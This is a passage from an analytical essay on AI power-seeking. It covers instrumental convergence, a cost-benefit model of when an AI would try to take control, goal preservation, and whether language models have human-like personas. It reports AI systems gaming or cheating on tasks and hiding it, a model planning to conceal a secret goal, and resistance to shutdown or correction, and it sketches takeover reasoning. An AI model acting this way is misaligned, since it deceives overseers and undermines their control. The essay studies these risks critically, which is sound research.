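Tarsney considers a natural measure of power, which takes the highest probability the agent could give each event, meaning each set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities over all events. With three outcomes there are eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one. The average is 5.5/8, or about 0.69, for eliminating and 5.2/8, or 0.65, for boosting. Eliminating therefore gives more power by this measure, but a population that is hard to please would still choose to boost.

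The problem matters less for an agent that could get almost any outcome it wanted, since that much power is useful for nearly every goal. For smaller gains in power, we may need to know something about an AI's goals to tell which of two positions is more useful to it.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also studies an agent with random goals, but he reaches a more sceptical conclusion than Tarsney. He imagines that the agent, Sia, has some desire about every possible world, meaning every complete way things could turn out, including what Sia itself does. No world is likelier than any other to satisfy Sia, and knowing how much it desires one world doesn't help predict how much it desires another. He proves that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

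Instrumental convergence is still possible, because with three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to turn out best. Gallow finds three such biases.

Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with a guaranteed result is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act that might lead to many different worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually middling and seldom the highest. The bias can be small. Suppose Sia can choose between two acts with guaranteed results and a coin toss between two other results, and that the values it gives to results are drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). It chooses the coin toss about 30 percent of the time and each of the other acts about 35 percent.

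Sia is also biased towards keeping its current desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would guarantee that it chooses the first. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever prize it likes better. Even if Sia also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them gives it the better of two random values, while changing them gives it only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

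Finally, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. If five prizes arrive on successive days and it can take only one, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, which happens one time in five, and otherwise waits. The same counting argument explains why the robot went through the door.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more choices than stopping, so the bias towards more choices favours playing. Improving its own mind might leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it would do once it was cleverer.

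A common complaint about Gallow's models is that they leave out the actions that matter, such as gaining resources that make later actions more effective. His proof that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts is especially easy to misread when an act is a whole plan. Suppose Sia can take what is in an unlocked drawer, or fetch a key and take what is in one of three locked drawers. For any two of these four plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But three of the four begin with fetching the key, so there is a three in four chance that the best plan begins that way. Bostrom's thesis is about steps like fetching the key, so it doesn't require that one complete plan be better than another for most goals.

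Gallow can accept the example, since it is a case of the bias towards further choices that he describes. But he doubts that money, technology and the rest usually work like the key. They take effort to get, a longer list of options takes longer to think about, and having more options than others may cause resentment. The results of new technology are also hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance could make Sia less likely to pursue it.

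His assumption that desires for different worlds are independent makes this harder to judge. An AI that wants paperclips will like a world with a million and one paperclips about as much as a world with a million, and much more than a world with none. Sia's desires have no such pattern, so steel and electricity do not reliably lead to worlds it prefers. They do for the paperclip maker, and for any agent with a goal it can always achieve more of. An AI that only has to bring one quart of milk has much less use for steel and electricity, and no use for them after the milk has arrived.

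## Whether an AI would pursue power as far as domination

Even if power is useful for almost any goal, an AI might not try to take it from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument that an AI would try into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

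1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could gain from having power over people. (65 percent)
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems. (80 percent)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. (40 percent)
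4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and will do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. (65 percent)
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40 percent)
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. (95 percent)

Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His argument doesn't require a single AI to take over the world, because many systems could each take some power until people had none left. He says this would be worse than an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively spread, because an AI that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it.

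### From useful to catastrophic

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend partly on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse here:

- Power would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

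Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can also pursue some power without wanting all of it. Like most people, Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, but few people seek great power when doing so would seriously harm others. Hardly anyone tries to control all of humanity, partly because most people don't find the idea appealing.

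Clark (2026), who expects AI to resist human control, argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's ability to overrule an AI lowers its chances of achieving almost any goal it regards as settled. But he grants that if we don't know how large this effect is, we have found only an incentive to resist and can't yet predict what the AI will do.

The bank example depends on Thorstad's scruples, which a misaligned AI might not share. An AI with a goal such as making paperclips has no reason to care about fairness unless it has learned to, perhaps from people.

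Thorstad's claim about catastrophic pursuit is also stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires, which is only that some of the systems in use go that far and nobody stops them. Hardly any humans want to rule the world, but a few have conquered as much of it as they could reach, and millions died as a result. If companies ran 10 million AI agents and one in 100,000 wanted to take over, there would be 100 such agents. They would have to overcome all the other agents as well as humans, though, so their rarity would still matter a great deal.

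### How misaligned an AI would have to be

Carlsmith uses misalignment to link the usefulness of power to the loss of human control. Thorstad reconstructs this step as the claim that people will soon build and use many misaligned AI systems, and that such systems would probably pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad objects that an AI can be misaligned without being dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humans. The argument depends on a much worse kind of misalignment, and he describes two possibilities. In catastrophic underweighting, an AI cares far too little about whether humans lose control. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal would outweigh the loss of human control.

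For example, suppose an AI gives each paperclip a value of one point and counts seizing control from humans as a loss of a million points. If control of the world would let the AI make a billion paperclips, their value would far outweigh even this large loss. An AI that counted seizing control as a loss of only ten points would be giving it too little weight, and might seize control for a small box of paperclips.

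Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then did the same where they were scarce and destroyed the forest. But he doubts that such mistakes would become large enough to support the argument.

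Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that people ask to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone alive tumours to test its drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. GPT-4o answered no, and that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

This is good evidence against the idea that an AI would take instructions absurdly literally because it didn't understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. GPT-4o had no opportunity to give anyone cancer, and an AI that did plan to harm people would have good reason to give the same answer, since, as Thorstad notes, announcing a plan to disempower humanity would hardly help it succeed.

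### More power rather than what?

An AI might care nothing about human control and still have no use for the whole world. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin approaches this issue by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes achieving the goal more likely, but we also have to say more likely than what.

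Comparing an action with doing nothing can fail to show that it promotes a goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing the action with whatever the agent would otherwise have done can fail too. Suppose Artie can get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but it makes no difference to his chances because he would otherwise have got the job by writing to the dean.

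Sharadin's solution is to compare one specific action with another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

P(goal, given A) > P(goal, given B)

where P stands for probability. Writing to the head rather than doing something that would cost Artie the job promotes his goal, while writing to the head rather than the dean does not.

This affects Bostrom's thesis. We should worry about whether a superintelligence would acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, and for many goals extreme resources don't help more. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum right now, a dollar will do as well as a million. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but that would be alarming only if a superintelligence had to choose between those two options, and people could prevent this by guaranteeing it a moderate income. Sharadin compares the usual reasoning to an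 argument about a man called Brett. Whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison, but his neighbours are safe as long as he can eat something else.

A referee suggested to Sharadin that most of the goals we can expect a superintelligence to have might require extreme resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a good reason to believe this, and that Bostrom can't use this defence because his argument is supposed to work without any knowledge of the AI's goals. That is a fair criticism of Bostrom, but people who worry about real AI systems can use what they know about the goals companies are likely to give those systems, such as making as much money as possible.

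An AI with a modest goal, such as getting some gum, could still benefit from more power, because the shop might have run out. Tarsney shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in return for power that improves its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. But an AI that is already 99 percent sure of getting its gum can improve its chances by only one percentage point. Taking over the world for that would make sense only if it took almost no effort or resources and was almost certain to work.

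### When it would pay to try

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that an AI can either leave things as they are or try to take control of the world. Success has a value of 1 and failure has a value of 0. Leaving things as they are has a value of s, for "status quo", which is close to 1 if the AI already gets nearly everything it wants. Trying to seize power has a cost of c, which measures how much the AI objects to doing it, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is p, the expected utility of trying is

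p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c

The AI tries if this is greater than s, which means that

p > s + c

| Value of the status quo (s) | Aversion to seizing power (c) | s + c | Chance of success at which the AI tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Above 30 percent |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Above 90 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Never |

Contentment makes an AI more cautious but doesn't guarantee safety. An AI with an s of 0.9 and no scruples leaves people alone if its chance of success is 80 percent and tries to take over if its chance is 95 percent. Since greater capability raises its chance of success, such an AI could behave well for years and then try to take over without any change in what it wanted.

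A strong scruple can stop an AI no matter how capable it becomes, because p can't be greater than 1. This is why Thorstad doesn't rob the bank even if he is sure to get away with it. The more content the AI is, the smaller the scruple can be. An s of 0.9 is enough if c is 0.1, but an s of 0.3 is enough only if c is at least 0.7.

The calculation also shows why swamping is so dangerous. Both s and c are fractions of the value of success, so they shrink as that value grows. Take the AI that values each paperclip at one point and loses a million points by seizing control. Suppose it will make a million paperclips if it leaves things alone, and none if it tries to take over and fails. If control of the world would let it make 1.5 million paperclips, s and c are both about 0.67, so it never tries. If control would let it make a billion, seizing control still loses it a million points, but s and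 c are both 0.001, so it tries as soon as its chance of success is better than one in 500.

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, points out that the classic arguments depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says he had been too vague in some earlier work about what would make it rational for an AI to try. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. Whether she has good reason to try depends on how happy she is with her job, and on how much she would want the money if she had to spend the rest of her life in hiding. It also depends on her chance of success, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

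In the calculation, fear of failure raises the chance of success an AI requires, much as contentment does. If failure is worth −1 instead of 0, an AI with an s of 0.3 and no scruples tries only if its chance of success is above 65 percent, rather than 30 percent.

Carlsmith argues that great capability would weaken some of these restraints. An AI that was almost certain to succeed would have little reason to fear failure. It would also have many routes to power, so it could probably find one that its scruples allowed. Suppose an AI hates violence, so that c is 0.8 for an armed takeover but only 0.05 for persuading people to give it control. If s is 0.9, it never tries force, but it tries persuasion once its chance of success is above 95 percent. A scruple can therefore stop a very capable AI permanently only if it applies to every route to power. Such a scruple is probably harder to train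 into an AI than an aversion to violence.

People can still influence every part of the calculation. Better security lowers p, and giving an AI more of what it wants raises s. Training might raise c. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI focus too much on either making an AI's motives perfect or making it impossible for the AI to do harm. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, though neither works perfectly.

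### Near-absolute power

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about very capable AI. An agent with absolute power could bring about whichever outcome it liked best, so no position could be better for it. Real agents can't have quite that much power, but one that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well off. Tarsney concludes that this much power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they could already expect to do very well without it (a high s) or the costs of seeking it were very high (a high c). Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting an AI's behaviour the closer the AI is to being able to take near-absolute power.

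An AI could want such power without wanting to harm anyone. Thorstad notes that an agent could seek power in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. But if an AI could bring about nearly any outcome even when people resisted, it would dominate them in the republican sense, however it used that power.

The thesis may predict much less in a world with many powerful AI systems. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking more power is risky for them and means giving up other things they might want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that if AI systems were in a similar position, we could infer relatively little about what they would do from the fact that power is useful.

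Suppose that 11 equally capable AI systems each want sole control of the world. Only one can win, so each has at most about a 9 percent chance. That isn't enough even for an AI with no scruples and an s of 0.3. But the systems might join forces against humans and divide the world among themselves. Their rivalry would protect people only if they found such a deal hard to make, or if some of them sided with humans.

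Tarsney also considers an AI that dislikes seeking power, a possibility his theorems leave out. If we know nothing about an AI's goals, he suggests, it is as likely to be attracted to power as to be averse to it. Agents might then still be more likely, on balance, to choose positions with more power. But developers don't choose goals at random, and they can train an AI to avoid seeking power. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to align them. But he says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

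### Whether an AI would maximize expected utility

Tarsney's results and the calculation above both assume that an AI maximizes expected utility. An agent's choices fit this description if its preferences meet four standard conditions, which Clark also assumes in his argument:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or values them equally.
- Transitivity: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it prefers tea to juice.
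- Continuity: if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, then some gamble between tea and juice is exactly as good to it as coffee.
- Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 50 percent chance of tea to a 50 percent chance of coffee, as long as it gets the same thing if it loses either gamble.

People often violate these conditions, but one argument is that a highly trained AI wouldn't, because violating them leads to losses. Suppose that an AI prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one it prefers. After three swaps, it has the drink it started with and is three pence poorer. Training would tend to eliminate behaviour that causes such losses.

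Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, and Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that it fails. An agent may be able to avoid losses without meeting all four conditions. For example, someone might have no preference between careers in law and music, even if the legal career comes with an extra £1,000. If she valued the two careers equally, the £1,000 would settle the matter, so her preferences are incomplete. She might lose the £1,000 by swapping the better-paid legal career for the musical one, and then swapping that for the legal career without the extra money. But she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up.

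The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed designing AI to have incomplete preferences. The AI would have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later, so it wouldn't give anything up to delay its own shutdown. Clark acknowledges that his argument doesn't apply to such an AI.

But an agent doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to seek power. Burglars presumably violate the four conditions as often as everyone else does, but they still commit burglaries. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on utility maximization in his 2021 argument. In his 2025 essay, he requires only that an AI choose between plans, carry out the one it chooses, consider seizing power as an option, and care about some result far enough in the future for the power to be useful. An AI that has to finish some code in the next ten minutes probably doesn't have time to gain power that would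 help.

Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of these requirements, and that companies will want agents that meet them more fully. An AI that can run a company for five years has to plan well and care about results years away. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AI whose goals extend indefinitely into the future, though an AI might acquire such goals by accident.

Tarsney's proofs and the exact threshold in the calculation depend on the AI maximizing expected utility. Even without that assumption, an AI that planned well would probably be more inclined to seize power if it expected to succeed and had little to lose.

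### Whether an AI would protect its goals

A superintelligence that let people change its goals would be much less dangerous, because people could correct their mistakes. If Bostrom is right that goal preservation is a convergent value, most superintelligences would resist such changes. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an AI to preserve its goals.

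They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night, when there is no cake to eat, and turns down a piece on Tuesday, when eating cake is no longer her goal. They argue that she therefore never failed to take a necessary means to a goal she had.

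A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* responds by adapting another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

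Southan and his co-authors anticipate this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to get rid of something she needed on the second day, for instance by throwing away her paint. But they think that giving up the goal itself is an exception, because by the time the wall fails to turn blue, a blue wall is no longer her goal. The critic's argument seems stronger, because means-rationality requires Marian to take the necessary means while she has the goal, and on the first day she has the goal and could press the button.

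The disagreement depends partly on how an agent judges the future. An agent will press the button if it judges tomorrow by the goal it has today, but it may see no reason to if it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day. Another participant in the discussion points out that the second kind of agent would want to give itself very easy goals. Marian, for example, could save herself two days' work by deciding that she liked the wall as it was.

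The paper's conclusion is also narrow, since Southan and his co-authors deny only that an AI would be irrational to abandon its goals. In the discussion, Southan agrees that preserving a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. An AI that abandoned its goals easily might accept correction from people, but it might also drift into worse goals than those they gave it.

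## What it means for an AI to be built in human image

People use arguments from instrumental convergence to predict what an AI would do when nobody knows its goals. Today's leading systems learned from human writing, so we may be able to predict more about them. How much more depends on how they resemble people. There are at least four possibilities, and honesty can illustrate all of them.

| Kind of likeness | What it would mean for honesty | Do language models have it? |
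|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Knowing what people know about honesty, such as that perjury is a crime | Yes |
| Shared concepts | Sorting new cases into honest and dishonest ones much as people do | Largely |
| Human-like character | Usually telling the truth, and apologising when caught in a lie | They often behave as if they do |
| Human-like mechanism | Telling the truth because of something that works like guilt or pride in a human brain | Probably not |

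An AI can have some of these without the others. A con artist shares everyone else's concept of honesty but isn't honest, and an AI could be the same. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss chatbots that fed users' delusions, even though the same chatbots say that doing this is harmful and wrong when asked in the abstract. Perhaps a chatbot loses track of what it knows after six hours with a disturbed user, or perhaps its knowledge of kindness never drove its behaviour.

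A human skill doesn't require a human character or mechanism either. In 1996 an early version of the IBM computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against world chess champion Garry Kasparov, who called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". But as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, Deep Blue found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of positions and had no passion for chess.

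The most direct way to give an AI a human mechanism would be brain emulation, scanning someone's brain in great detail and simulating it on a computer. The emulation would presumably share that person's character, whether kind or dishonest. Steven Byrnes studies a less literal possibility, an AI that learns roughly as the brain does and has built-in social drives. He doubts that people are born wanting status, because the idea is too abstract for genes to specify. He thinks a simpler innate drive makes other people's approval rewarding, and that pride, obeying norms and seeking status all grow out of it. An AI that learned the same way but lacked the social drives might be as clever as a person and not care what anyone thought of it.

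Language models are not brain emulations, and nobody designed them to have drives that work like ours. Their artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones. If they have something like a human character, they must have got it some other way.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, offers an explanation of how this could happen. They say that many others had the idea before them. Step by step, it goes like this:

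1. During pretraining, the network learns to simulate personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots. In one story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Continuing the story sensibly requires some grasp of what each of them wants and knows.
2. Developers give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" to continue. At this stage the Assistant is one more character, and the network writes what such a character would probably say.
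3. Each answer that post-training encourages is evidence about the Assistant, so the network shifts towards the sort of character who would answer that way.
4. The Assistant's traits then largely explain how the finished product behaves.

The third step explains some strange results. When researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it also began to give 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the 1880s. The training examples contained nothing about states, but somebody who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general.

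The network can also learn about a character from a description. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of Pangolin, an AI assistant that answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Assistants also make humanlike remarks that no developer would have wanted. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. While running a vending machine business, it told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic when playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does.

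Some of the characters are not human. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with a reminder not to reveal its secret goal. Claude continued the reasoning by stating that the goal was to make paperclips and planning to keep this secret. It then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

Claude's post-training very probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips. The network was trained on text that says dangerous AIs want paperclips, and it was continuing a text about an AI with a secret. The completion is poor evidence that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had already written that there was a secret and left only its details to be filled in. It is much better evidence that an assistant can take its traits from stories, including stories that people wrote as warnings.

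### Evidence from inside the network

If the Assistant is a character learned in pretraining, its traits should exist in the network before post-training begins. Researchers can look for a pattern of activity that goes with a trait, such as flattery. They can then strengthen that pattern, which they call steering, to see whether the model flatters people more.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such patterns, taken from early in pretraining, could still steer the finished assistant. This suggests that post-training adjusts how strongly a trait shows rather than creating it. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple detector could identify emotional content from a network's activity as well before post-training as after it. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern that separates the Assistant from other characters. It also exists before post-training,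 when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activity that went with each emotion. They then tested these patterns on new material, including a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose in the message to a life-threatening level, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker, before Claude began its reply.

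These patterns also affect what Claude does. When the researchers gave it programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. With "desperate" strengthened, it sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical.

These patterns resemble human emotions in what they do, but not necessarily in how they work. They mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's feelings and may return to Claude's own at the end. A person in a bad mood, by contrast, doesn't usually cheer up just by describing someone cheerful. Anthropic says none of this shows whether Claude feels anything.

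Researchers may also find human-like patterns because those are the ones they can recognise. Marks and colleagues compare this to looking for something only under a streetlight. Post-training creates some new patterns, although in one study they made up less than 1 percent of the total.

### Mistakes no person would make

Assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't look like any human character. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 computed internally that the equation was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer to true. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why such strings would persuade any plausible character.

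Marks and colleagues reply that an author's limits affect what the author's characters can do. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know better. Similarly, the network may be trying to portray a competent assistant and failing. They think the strings of gibberish disrupt the network itself rather than the character it portrays.

This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If human-like behaviour supports it and inhuman behaviour is only bad acting, it isn't clear what would count against it. A critic in the online discussion of Marks and colleagues' post similarly complains that they could have explained the opposite of many of their results equally well. The critic admits that this is harder to say of the bird names, but would be more impressed by surprising predictions made in advance.

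### Who has the aims

Even if the Assistant is a human-like character, something else in the system might also have aims. Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme pictures. In one, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. In the other, the network is like an operating system. It runs the Assistant, which may have aims, but has none of its own.

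The difference matters a great deal for domination. If only the Assistant has aims, people can learn them by studying its character. But if a shoggoth has the aims, people could learn almost nothing about them from the Assistant's kindness, even if that kindness were sincere.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the aims to belong to the Assistant persona. The first is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has. The second is that training, like evolution, tends to adapt what is already there. A bat's wing and a human arm, for example, have the same basic bones because both evolved from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Similarly, a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals has little need to develop a separate way of pursuing them. It could still develop one, though. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so whatever drives it can't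 be a persona.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If the coin lands heads, Claude will solve a probability problem, a kind of task it likes. If it lands tails, Claude will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result, so the next word is the user's, not the Assistant's. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, the same network before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about one half.

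A perfectly neutral simulator wouldn't do this, because Claude's preferences don't affect a coin. But the result doesn't much support the shoggoth view either. The preference that appeared in the user's half of the conversation was the Assistant's own, and a monster with alien aims would have no obvious reason to share it. Outside conversations, there is usually no sign of any aims, though a shoggoth that was biding its time might not show any either. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

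There are also possibilities in between. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know. No character would have lied, but the user would still be deceived. Marks and colleagues call the part of the network that switches characters a router. They aren't sure which of these pictures is right.

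### Alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives an AI a mixture of strange drives beneath its humanlike behaviour. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, though most likely it would like a mixture of many such things. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, but a much more intelligent AI might pursue each of them very differently.

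Their evidence is mostly about how AI behaves in unusual situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them. Conversations between language models can turn into gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models describe as delightful. According to one user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places harder to spot.

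The behavior in that last case seems common among people. Yudkowsky and Soares also count it as inhuman when a chatbot mentions its hunger pangs or a holiday with its ex-wife, whereas Marks and colleagues count Claude's claim to be wearing a blue blazer as a sign of human likeness. Both readings are reasonable, because these claims describe ordinary human life, but only a liar or a very confused person would make them falsely. Such remarks can't settle whether an AI is human-like, because a human-like character and an alien imitator could both make them.

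Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument, based on mechanism, for why their actress can study drunks and stay sober. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on human training data, they say that people predict how an angry friend will behave partly by feeling a little angry themselves, which works because human brains are alike. A network starts out nothing like a brain, so it has to find another method. Becoming drunk or angry would also get in its way, since it has to keep track of many different people and might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol.

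Anthropic's results are compatible with this, but they make the comparison with an actress less reassuring to people who think the performance doesn't matter. An actress playing a thief takes only props, whereas Claude hands in real code when it plays a desperate programmer. If the performance never stopped, it would hardly matter to anyone else whether there was a feeling behind it. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to stop, or to become unrecognisable, once an AI has much more freedom than it had in training.

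In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith doubts that an AI's drives would be this alien. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which shaped humans to spread their genes, yet humans invented contraception. But natural selection couldn't have made people care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early in training. It could learn them without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks having them so early makes them more likely to shape what it cares about.

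He is also struck by how well fairly simple training has worked. Assistants mostly behave decently, even in situations somewhat unlike those in their training. He complains that pessimists treat every strange failure as evidence that AI is hard to align, but don't treat the many successes as evidence that it is easy. The fact that a single failure may be enough for a catastrophe is a good reason to worry about rare failures, but not a reason to think that AI is alien.

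Carlsmith adds that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. He knows of no especially worrying case in which an AI went rogue to pursue a truly bizarre goal. The fact that an AI's behaviour comes from a tangle of separate mechanisms doesn't prove much either, because human behaviour does too.

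Still, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, partly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. He finds it quite plausible that if we understood how AI systems make decisions, their motives would look very strange. He found one model's written reasoning creepy. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had studied that model for signs of scheming. He also thinks the strangeness may persist or grow as AI becomes more powerful, but he argues that an AI can be safe without human-like motives.

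Carlsmith's view seems the best supported of these, at least for present systems. The evidence for shared concepts is strong, and the evidence that those concepts influence behaviour is fairly good, but neither shows how much other factors influence it.

### Whether the likeness will last

Pretraining makes language models human-like, so longer post-training might make them less so. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of psychology experiments on 208,021 people. They measured how much probability each model gave to the answers that participants chose. In one experiment, participants had to say whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were real, and one of them rejected "seaplane". A model that predicts people well has to allow for mistakes like that.

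Models nearly always did worse after post-training. The average effect was 0.11 for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason, on a scale where statisticians usually call 0.2 small. But the effect is growing. In Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the loss from training to follow instructions has increased with each generation:

| Generation | Loss of human likeness |
|---|---|
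| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same generations, models that had only been pretrained got better at predicting how people behave, but post-training moves newer models further away from behaving that way.

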